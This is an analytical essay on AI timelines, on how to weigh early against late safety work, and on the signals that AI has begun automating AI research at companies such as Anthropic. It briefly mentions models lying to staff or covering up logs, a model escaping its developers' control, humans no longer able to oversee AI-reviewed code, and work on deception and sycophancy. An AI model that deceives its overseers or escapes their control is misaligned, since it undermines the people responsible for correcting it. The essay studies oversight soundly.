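This degree is therefore not worth taking for anyone who thinks that early effort counts at least a quarter more than later effort, so the exact value of 3 hardly matters. Even at 3, a degree that more than doubled someone's yearly effect would be worth taking, for instance if it were the only way into a much more influential job. The multiplier of a third for the years after 2036 does not affect the choice, because Levin assumes that the degree makes no difference by then.

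The shares of importance matter just as much. If the share before 2029 rises and the other three shrink in proportion, the degree stops being the better choice once the early share passes about 17.5%, even if leverage is the same in every period. That is only 2.5 percentage points above Levin's figure, and forecasters have recently changed their estimates by much more. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%, and described these guesses as unstable. Ord had cited Patel's earlier median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job like a person. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

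*Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, draws a different lesson from such sensitivity. It argues that an intervention that depends on every small update to the forecasts is probably too finicky to work on. The master's example partly supports this. Near the break-even point the options are almost equally good, so a wrong choice loses little. But skipping the degree loses only 3 points if leverage turns out to be equal, while taking it loses 27 if early leverage turns out to be 3.

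Levin also assumes that work affects only decisions made in the same period. In practice, a policy adviser who helps write a law in 2028 may influence decisions through the 2030s, which is another reason to start at once. However, a degree is a fairly flexible choice, since it is still useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research designed specifically for a distant arrival is harder to do well, because researchers must guess what AI development will look like by then. Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree, and is not sure that the AI safety field's present allocation is far from the one these weights imply.

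### Allowing for lead time

The same weights give a rough test for any project, if importance is spread evenly within each period and the project has a steady effect once it is ready. A project that begins at the end of 2026 and takes five years has no effect until 2032. It reaches a quarter of the weight on 2029–2032 and all the weight on later years, about 38% in total. To match work that is useful immediately, it must be about 2.6 times as effective per year.

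The last column below doubles the share of importance assigned to the period before 2029, from 15% to 30%, as a planner might after the forecasts of November 2026. It shrinks the other shares in proportion and keeps the multipliers the same.

| Lead time from the end of 2026 | How good the project must be, with Levin's weights | With 30% of importance before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
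| 2 years | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 5 years | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
| 10 years | 7.8 times | 12.6 times |

As Ord argues, a five-year project that would achieve ten times as much as the alternative is still worth doing even with the earlier dates. A ten-year project with the same tenfold advantage is worth doing with Levin's weights but not with the earlier dates.

### Why researchers and funders get different advice

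Levin applies a single set of multipliers to all work. The Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, January 2026) instead treats leverage as depending on the kind of work and the resource someone can offer. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. Progress after automation is fast, leaving little time to use AI labour before superintelligence. In the 2035 scenario, China has a substantial chance of leading, society has had about a decade to get used to AI at its current level, and progress after automation is probably slower. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and people may have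 a long time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour.

Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of improving the long-term future. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* the value of the future if people avoid it. If a takeover counts as worth nothing, the expected value is *P* × *V*. Work on takeover risk raises *P*, and each percentage point is worth more when *V* is high. Work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, raises *V*, and that improvement is worth more when *P* is high.

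People often argue that early arrival deserves priority because takeover risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. Forethought grants both points but adds that *V* also differs between the scenarios. To estimate *V*, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. In the table, Taylor's figure comes first, and each row assumes that people have avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above.

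| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, mainly war and engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
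| Resulting value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The future is worth about 30% more if advanced AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 by Taylor's figures, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. Early arrival lowers the value mainly because very few people might end up with power, and late arrival mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the ranking of the dates.

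Only the first row is explained in much detail. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance and the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Such an advantage then leads to extreme concentration of power in about 50% of cases for China and 22% for the United States. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.187, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. But the change in this row between 2027 and 2035 raises the value of the future by only 5 to 8%. The rows on values and reflection raise it by 10 to 22% each, and Taylor calls the numbers there "illegible guesses". MacAskill feels particularly unconfident about the last row. Their estimates of how likely power is to go to people with good enough values also differ by more than a factor of three. That difference mostly cancels out when they compare dates, so their ratios look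 similar.

Both expected at first that later arrival would mean a better future. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 highest. They think the reminder to consider *V* at all matters more than their estimate of it.

If the estimate is right, someone working on takeover risk should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30 to 50% more in that scenario than in 2035. For example, a researcher who could cut it by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. If AI comes soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and there won't be time to train many more.

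For the same reason, they doubt that funders meet it. Donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, but by 2035 they could have built up organizations gradually and might have more time to buy AI labour. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of AI safety's money and staff, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, which over eight years would multiply its resources roughly two- to sixfold. Donors who spend later would also face more competition, since governments and other donors would have had longer to recognize the problem. Working out how much a funder should hold back requires a separate spending model.

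Forethought tentatively recommends that people working on improving *V* focus instead on scenarios where AI is more than ten years away, because a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, so their work is more likely to matter. It is unsure whether they could achieve more in those scenarios, since they would understand the problems better but have less influence over whoever was building AI. Of the arguments against focusing on early arrival, Greenblatt is most sympathetic to this one, but is not persuaded that work on *V* has more leverage later or that it should make up a large fraction of the total.

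The note deliberately omits the probability of each scenario, so planners must add their own estimates. A funder who thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one should still aim at 2035 if a dollar would reduce takeover risk at least 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in that scenario. The November 2026 forecasts raise the probability of the 2027 scenario but leave only about a year to spend money on it. They therefore strengthen the case for immediate work by researchers more than the case for a rush of grants.

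Wiblin reports that Ord would likewise divide the work among people. Governments and the safety community should make sure someone covers each plausible period, but individuals needn't each work on all of them. People well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. They may feel foolish if it does, but Ord doesn't think that would show they chose badly.

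## Recognizing that the window has opened

A plan that covers many years in which AI research might take off usually reserves resources, such as money or staff, for when it does, so someone has to decide when that has happened. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra ranked the kinds of evidence that could signal the start. Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect but the least informative. The most informative evidence is a company's own observation that it is making discoveries faster than before, but this comes very late.

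### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. Once models get nearly everything right, the scores can barely rise, and models now reach that point quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses its model Claude to develop AI, describes two cases. Models went from fixing a few per cent of the real software bugs in SWE-bench to fixing nearly all of them in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to rerun a published paper's code and reproduce the results, they went from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months. METR's time horizons have a similar problem. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because that was about the most its tasks could measure.

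Cotra also said that even a perfect score on every benchmark then in use would not have convinced her that a model could take over the world. She expected people to replace each exhausted benchmark with a harder one, and doubted that scores alone would ever lead anyone to sound the alarm. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most of these tests cover software engineering and leave out the choice of which ideas to pursue. Real research also has vaguer goals and slower feedback than the tests do.

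Some of Anthropic's internal tests come closer to research. In one, a model gets the code that trains a small AI system and is asked to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But people set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

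In a test of judgement, models also became better at spotting a researcher's poor choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

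Even a real jump in scores doesn't show what caused it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's combined index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024, around when companies began building models that reason at length before answering. Anyone who treated faster-rising scores as the start of crunch time would have dated it to spring 2024, when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code.

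### Code written by AI

Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes, and Cotra thought they did so partly to brag. Claude wrote a few per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Infobae reported that the share had passed 90%, citing a securities filing (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures of 80% for OpenAI, from its president Greg Brockman, and 75% for Google, from its chief executive Sundar Pichai. Pichai said that engineers approve the code.

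These figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's figure for May covers lines of code in production that its tools can trace to Claude. Its leaders were already quoting 90% or more, because they also counted scripts and experimental code. Some of the apparent rise between May and September may therefore come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of productivity. If AI writes 90% of the code and people write as much as they always did, total output is ten times as large. But one guess, in a post from Redwood Research, is that engineers in that position would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets them easily produce a lot of code that is worth little.

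Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate productivity from the volume of code. This is a personal view, and some colleagues disagree with it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. If coding took up a share *β* of a researcher's time before AI, code output has risen by a factor *M*, and AI helps with nothing else, then in a standard economic model the researcher's total output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. With *β* = 0.5 and *M* = 8, this is about 2.8. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same result, as METR's early data loosely suggest, and helps less with the most important code, the figure falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

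According to Infobae, the same filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa's formula would convert this into a 6.7-fold rise in output from coding alone. It seems more likely that most of the extra lines are worth much less than the old ones. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, now generate diagrams of project tasks and redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check, which they would never have bothered to do by hand. At such volumes, lines of code are probably no longer a useful signal.

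### Changes that AI both writes and reviews

Cotra wanted companies to report what fraction of their code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This fraction measures how much authority people have handed over to AI as well as how capable it is.

None of the company figures above gives this fraction, but indirect evidence suggests it is rising. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged, and the company says that human review has become a bottleneck. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's model read what another has produced. Roon thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and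 colleagues also found that code output had risen in leading open-source AI projects while reviewers made fewer comments per line.

But a rise in AI review might mean either that AI reviews well or that people can't keep up and have stopped trying. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, which is useful but means it would have missed most of them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend tracking defects in AI-written work alongside how much oversight each piece received.

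The closest published figure to the one Cotra wanted is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work on Epoch AI's scale. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. On the same scale, AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work.

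An outsider can't easily check these ratings, and a model might rate its own contribution generously. Under the definition, a person also still approves the output, though Bodkin and colleagues point out that this person need not understand it. But a moderate bias in the ratings would not explain such a steep rise unless the bias grew between February and August.

### Trials of developer speed

People's impressions of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best evidence for this, a randomized trial by METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers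 had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear faster just by writing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations, found evidence that five contributed, and concluded that the design of the experiment was unlikely to be the main cause. They warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

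METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because AI had become too useful for the experiment to work. More developers refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30 to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said it would be painful to spend 20 hours on something AI could finish in two. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Others worked on something else while their AI agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

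METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew about the trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

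Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Trials are also slow as start signals. METR reported on its second trial six months after starting it, which would be half of a 12-month crunch time. Cotra suggested that AI companies run trials themselves by giving some teams a new model earlier than others. This would be quicker and would measure the right people, though staff might resist working without the best model, as METR's developers did.

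### The speed of research

Cotra's ultimate measure is whether a company is discovering things faster. In April 2026 Anthropic said AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company considered its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR then put the pace in October at about double the historical rate. These judgements don't form a trend, because Anthropic made the first two and METR, an outside group, made the third with different methods.

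Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers must become to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic wrote in the spring that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean about 40-fold and strongly disagrees, guessing that fivefold would be enough. It also calculates that the AI Futures Project's model implies around eightfold. A formula that Kwa uses gives 3.5-fold, and Cotra later estimated about tenfold. If a company's researchers really do work five times as fast, overall progress has more than doubled according to Kwa's formula but is far from doubling according to Anthropic's estimate.

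Faster work doesn't guarantee faster progress either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace. In that case, AI could do more of the research each year without an intelligence explosion.

### Does late 2026 match Cotra's description?

In a single interview, Cotra described the start of crunch time in two ways. The looser description, that AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, already seems to fit Anthropic.

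But when she imagined the alarm going off, she described AI that had "fully or almost fully" automated research at the leading company, at which point ten years' worth of progress might take only a year or two. By this stricter description, the window had not yet opened. Fitting ten years of progress into two requires five times the usual pace, and at twice the usual pace it takes five years. Claude was also leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's work in August.

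There is less evidence about other companies. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI has reported how productive its staff are, how quickly they run experiments and how often they have to step in when AI does a task. Staff may step in less often because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because they only check whether the output looks right, so a falling rate doesn't show how much they have safely delegated. Google's 75% figure is only a share of code.

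### What companies keep private

The companies hold the most informative records, such as internal productivity data and logs of who or what made each change. Much of what outsiders know comes from the companies' researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that these researchers have an incentive to emphasize how much AI contributes.

Companies also have reasons to hide how fast they are learning. Cotra explained that a company that reveals very fast progress will prompt its rivals to pay closer attention and try to copy it, while one that reveals slow progress may lose investors. Reports of models lying to staff or covering up logs would also be embarrassing. An independent body could collect the figures and publish only an industry average, but there are so few leading companies that people could probably guess each company's figures.

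Outsiders also can't rely on model releases to learn what is happening. Companies use their best models internally before they sell them, and the reports that accompany a release come too late if a company has already used the model to speed up its research. Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they have a product to launch. They should accept this fairly readily, since they don't treat benchmark scores as sensitive. Figures on the pace of research would be far more useful, but companies are much less willing to share them.

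Two state laws deal with part of the problem: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A published framework can show what a company would count as dangerous acceleration, as Anthropic's does. An incident report might show that a model had escaped its developers' control.

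But neither law requires a company to publish how much of its research AI does or how fast that research is going. If an intelligence explosion happened with AI systems that followed instructions, there would be no incident to report. SB 53 comes closest to filling this gap. It requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the summaries don't go to the public. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which only helps if an employee recognizes the danger and is willing to speak up.

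### Telling the public or telling the government

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that companies might share more if the information went only to a government agency that could keep it secret. He once worked at the Australian government's Productivity Commission, which had the power to demand almost any document from any company, though he never saw it use that power. Chan and colleagues also favour confidential reporting for some sensitive measures, such as how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions.

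Cotra thought this would be better than nothing but much worse than publication. Nobody yet knows which indicators matter, so an agency couldn't just work through a checklist. An office of 10 or even 50 people, probably short of technical staff, would struggle to interpret the evidence in time and to get others to listen. If the data were public, many outside experts could debate what it meant. Cotra thought it would be especially powerful if a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, examined the data and announced a change of mind.

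She compared the alarm she had in mind to the alarm over COVID and to the weeks of public argument after Joe Biden's poor debate performance in 2024, which ended with him leaving the presidential race. A small group of officials could hardly have brought that about alone. Rumours at San Francisco parties wouldn't be enough either, because politicians in Washington or Brussels can't justify costly measures with gossip.

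Her argument is strongest for decisions that need wide support, such as a halt to AI development. A government that only wants to secure its own computer systems could act on a confidential report. Companies can also use both channels, publishing totals and giving officials the details.

### Whether any signal would create agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such moment of agreement will come. He describes experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke began to fill a room where people were answering a questionnaire. People who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time.

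In Yudkowsky's view, most people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds because everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving, rather than because the alarm is strong evidence of a fire. AI has no equivalent. People can always say that the latest advance is less impressive than it looks and that artificial general intelligence is decades away. Experts can misjudge how far off a technology is even when they are close to building it themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they achieved it two years later.

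The events of autumn 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. METR's report contained much of the kind of evidence Cotra had asked for, and people who already followed AI closely could respond to it without an alarm. But they still disagreed about how soon an intelligence explosion would come and what to do.

One way around this is to decide in advance what will count, as Anthropic did when it wrote a threshold of doubled progress into its safety policy. But an exact threshold may measure the wrong thing. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion.

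Their own proposal avoids measuring speed. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. If 10% of the work would fail, a pilot would need 22 audits to have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. Nobody has tried this at a leading AI company. The audits would show whether people had lost track of their own research, which could happen before or after AI began to speed it up greatly.

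### False alarms and missed alarms

An organization that can act alone doesn't need everyone to agree, but it still has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that the window has opened. A certain signal appears 80% of the time if it has, and 10% of the time if it hasn't.

In 1,000 such situations, the window would have opened in 100, and the signal would appear in 80 of those and in 90 of the other 900. So when the planner sees the signal, the chance that the window has opened is 80 out of 170, or about 47%. Even this good signal is slightly more likely than not to be a false alarm, because the window was unlikely to be open in the first place.

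If the signal doesn't appear, the chance that the window has opened falls to about 2%. Secrecy makes the signal's absence less reassuring. Suppose companies hide so much that the signal appears only 40% of the time when the window has opened. The chance is then about 7% without the signal and only 31% with it.

A second, independent signal of the original quality would raise the probability from 47% to about 88%. But real signals are seldom independent. Anthropic's code figures, its staff poll and METR's estimate all concern one company, and METR relied partly on that company's data. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If the planner checks every month, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, there is a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the window stays shut.

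Whether 47% is enough depends on what the planner would do. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if the window has opened, and *C* the loss from acting if it hasn't. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the window has opened is above *C*/(*B* + *C*).

| Possible action | Assumed cost of a false alarm | Act above | At 10% (before any signal) | At 47% (one signal) | At 88% (two independent signals) |
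|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse the plan | One twentieth of the benefit | 5% | Act | Act | Act |
| Move a team for three months | A quarter of the benefit | 20% | Wait | Act | Act |
| Cancel a long project | Equal to the benefit | 50% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| Take a costly step that nobody can reverse | Ten times the benefit | 91% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

A planner should therefore set different thresholds for different actions. The cheapest actions make sense before any signal appears. Waiting for a second signal before taking the rest uses up part of the window. If the window lasts 12 months and the second signal takes four months to arrive, a third of the time is gone. How much an early alarm is worth to a funder depends on how quickly it can spend its money.

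An essay posted on an effective altruism forum in early 2025 shows what a false alarm can look like. It argued that there was a good chance the field was entering crunch time, and that this should change what readers worked on. Its evidence included shorter forecasts from the heads of AI companies, a 25% score by OpenAI's o3 model on a hard mathematics benchmark, and plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. None of this measured how much AI was speeding up AI research. At that time Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code, and METR's trial would soon find that its developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

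If crunch time means that AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, the essay was more than a year and a half early. How much that hurt readers depended on which part of its advice they followed. Adopting AI tools for safety work took little effort and was easy to reverse. The essay also recommended heavily discounting multi-year plans, and someone who dropped an 18-month project as a result could have finished it before METR investigated Anthropic. Even at the time, one commenter disputed its advice to work at a leading AI company, arguing that researchers inside the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside.

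The essay partly answered this by arguing that even a 30% chance of powerful AI within four years could justify making that scenario a top priority, since it would come first and preparing for it often takes little away from longer-term work. That threshold is reasonable for preparations that disrupt little other work, but it is too low for cancelling a project that would be just as valuable as the work replacing it.

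Someone who relied on METR's trials would have made the opposite mistake. The first trial showed a slowdown, and in early 2026 METR called the second only very weak evidence of how much developers had sped up. A planner who insisted on a clear result from a randomized trial would still have been waiting when METR reported on Anthropic that autumn.

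## Whether work done before the window is worth more or less

Before any signal appears, planners have to decide which work to do immediately and which to leave until the window opens. Some would leave most of it because they expect safety work done during the window to be far more productive than the same work today.

There are good reasons to think that work done closer to the window is worth more. Ten years ago, researchers who wanted to make AI agents safe had no capable agents to experiment on, whereas those working shortly before dangerous systems arrive can test their methods on similar systems. They will also have clearer targets and more help from AI, perhaps enough for one person to do in a week what once took a team a year.

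Many campaigners for a pause rely on a similar expectation. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) points out that most of them admit a pause can't last forever, so its purpose is to give alignment research more time. Unless they expect a very long pause, they seem to assume that this research will go faster in future than it has so far.

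Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* adds that near the end, the AI safety field will be larger and perhaps more influential, and new opportunities to influence companies and governments may open up. The main reason late work might be worth less is crowding.

Crowding can cancel a very large gain in productivity. People often assume that research has logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of the total work done adds the same amount of progress. Under that assumption, the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total work already done. If AI raises that total a hundredfold, an extra hour must be 100 times as productive as an hour today to be worth the same.

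The effect also varies by topic. A company may assign thousands of AI researchers to stop its models from cheating at coding tasks, because the cheating annoys customers, and hardly any to a problem that matters only for superintelligence.

People who want to slow AI down mostly don't have to choose between acting early and acting late. Stein-Perlman expects that a policy that slows dangerous AI now would make similar policies more likely later. But a leading company that uses up its head start by slowing down now won't have it later. A temporary ban on the largest training runs would let the leaders' rivals keep working and catch up, while a higher price for computing power would slow everyone by about the same amount.

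### Ord's case for doing some things early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord concluded that the best time to work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) depends on the kind of work.

Ord's reason for waiting is nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to deal with it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. She couldn't have known this at the time, but could have achieved more by doing her research later.

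Other kinds of work gain from an early start. The earlier a field checks whether it is heading in the wrong direction and corrects itself, which is called course setting, the more of its later work benefits. Self-improvement, such as a degree, better management or political influence, is also useful for all the remaining years. Growth increases the labour available later. Ord thought that an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

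Ord was least certain about serial depth. Builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the first, and deep research may also need many stages done in sequence. Adding people doesn't speed up such work much, so it has to start early. Ord wasn't sure how early, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

Ord found it quite plausible that research on specific risks in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If both figures use the same baseline, the two kinds of work differed in value by a factor of 100. He gave no calculation for either figure. He advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and focusing more on specific risks in the decades after that. He still wanted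 some early research on specific risks, because it could show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the field and help it raise money.

This advice assumed plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group, which left 25 to 35 years. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024. When readers discussed the essay again in 2026, one thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced.

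### What survives if only a few years remain

Growing a movement and improving one's own skills lose most of their advantage when time is short. The table compares 30 years with three. For the movement, it uses the growth rates of 10 to 25% a year that Forethought gives for effective altruism. The training is an invented example that takes one year and then raises someone's output by 20%.

| Early effort | With 30 years left | With 3 years left |
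|---|---|---|
| Money invested at 3% a year | Grows 2.4-fold | Grows 1.1-fold |
| A movement that grows by 10–25% a year | Grows 17- to 800-fold, if growth never slows | Grows 1.3- to 2-fold |
| A year of training | Total output rises by 16% | Total output falls by 20% |

Course setting keeps much more of its value, because that value depends on how much effort is still to come rather than on how many years are left. If AI does most of the safety research in history during 2027 and 2028, nearly all the effort is still to come. Suppose AI will do 1,000 units of research and people have done 10 so far. Finding a direction that makes the AI's research 10% more useful would then be worth 100 units, ten times what people have done so far.

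Nearsightedness becomes less of a problem, because researchers already know most of the companies and techniques that will matter. But Ord also considered that people might later build tools that make the research easier, and that problem is now more pressing. In 2014, such tools might have been decades away. Today, someone could spend a year on experiments that AI could run in a weekend by the end of that year.

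Serial depth, the time a project needs because its steps must happen in order, matters more when less time remains. A two-year chain of steps was no reason to hurry when 30 years remained, but it is with three years left. AI may shorten steps that consist of thinking and coding, but it can do much less to speed up a legislature or the construction of a factory.

Planners who give substantial weight to later dates, as Ord still does, should keep some of the growth and training that a three-year deadline would rule out.

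### Additive and multiplicative models

How much early research is worth also depends on how it combines with the work AI does later. Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, and it doesn't matter how much of it is done by people and how much by AI. In the multiplicative model, people become managers of AI researchers, and their understanding multiplies what the AI does because progress depends on how well they can direct and judge the work.

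Let *H* stand for human understanding and *A* for AI effort. Suppose that research before the window raises *H* from 10 to 12, and that *A* is 1,000 once the window opens. In the additive model, the total rises from 1,010 to 1,012, or 0.2%. In the multiplicative model, output rises from 10,000 to 12,000, or 20%. The same improvement in human understanding produces a percentage gain about 100 times as large in the multiplicative model, where matching it with AI effort alone would take another 200 units.

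If output is *H*^*k* × *A*, where *H* is human understanding, then *k* = 1 gives the multiplicative model and *k* = 0 means that human understanding makes no difference. The true value of *k* may lie between the two. At *k* = 0.25, a 20% rise in *H* increases output by about 4.7%.

One reader of the essay found language models useful only for questions the reader could almost answer already, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before the right one. The reader concluded that AI multiplies competence, but that some people's competence on a subject is in effect negative. Such people could do worse with AI than without it.

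Another reader replied that supervising skill won't stay the bottleneck for long. Someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem early in crunch time could study the problem now to become a better supervisor, or could work on scalable oversight, meaning ways to check and control AI that is more capable than the people in charge of it. The reader preferred oversight because without it a company may not dare to use its most powerful models at all, and because progress on it would help with everyone's problems rather than just one.

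A critic objected that this depends on knowing whether a more powerful model is as safe to use as a weaker one. Experts' estimates of the chance of disaster range from 99% to 0.0001%, and the critic thought only fundamental research could narrow that range. The advocate of oversight expected much less disagreement about a particular model in a particular use, and thought it would be enough for a safety team to be equally worried by two plans. That standard is easier to apply, but it still relies on how well the people on the safety team understand the risks.

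### How much human expertise added in 2026

Direct guidance from experts has recently added little on problems that can be scored automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The AI read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and then moved on to the next method, for up to 48 hours.

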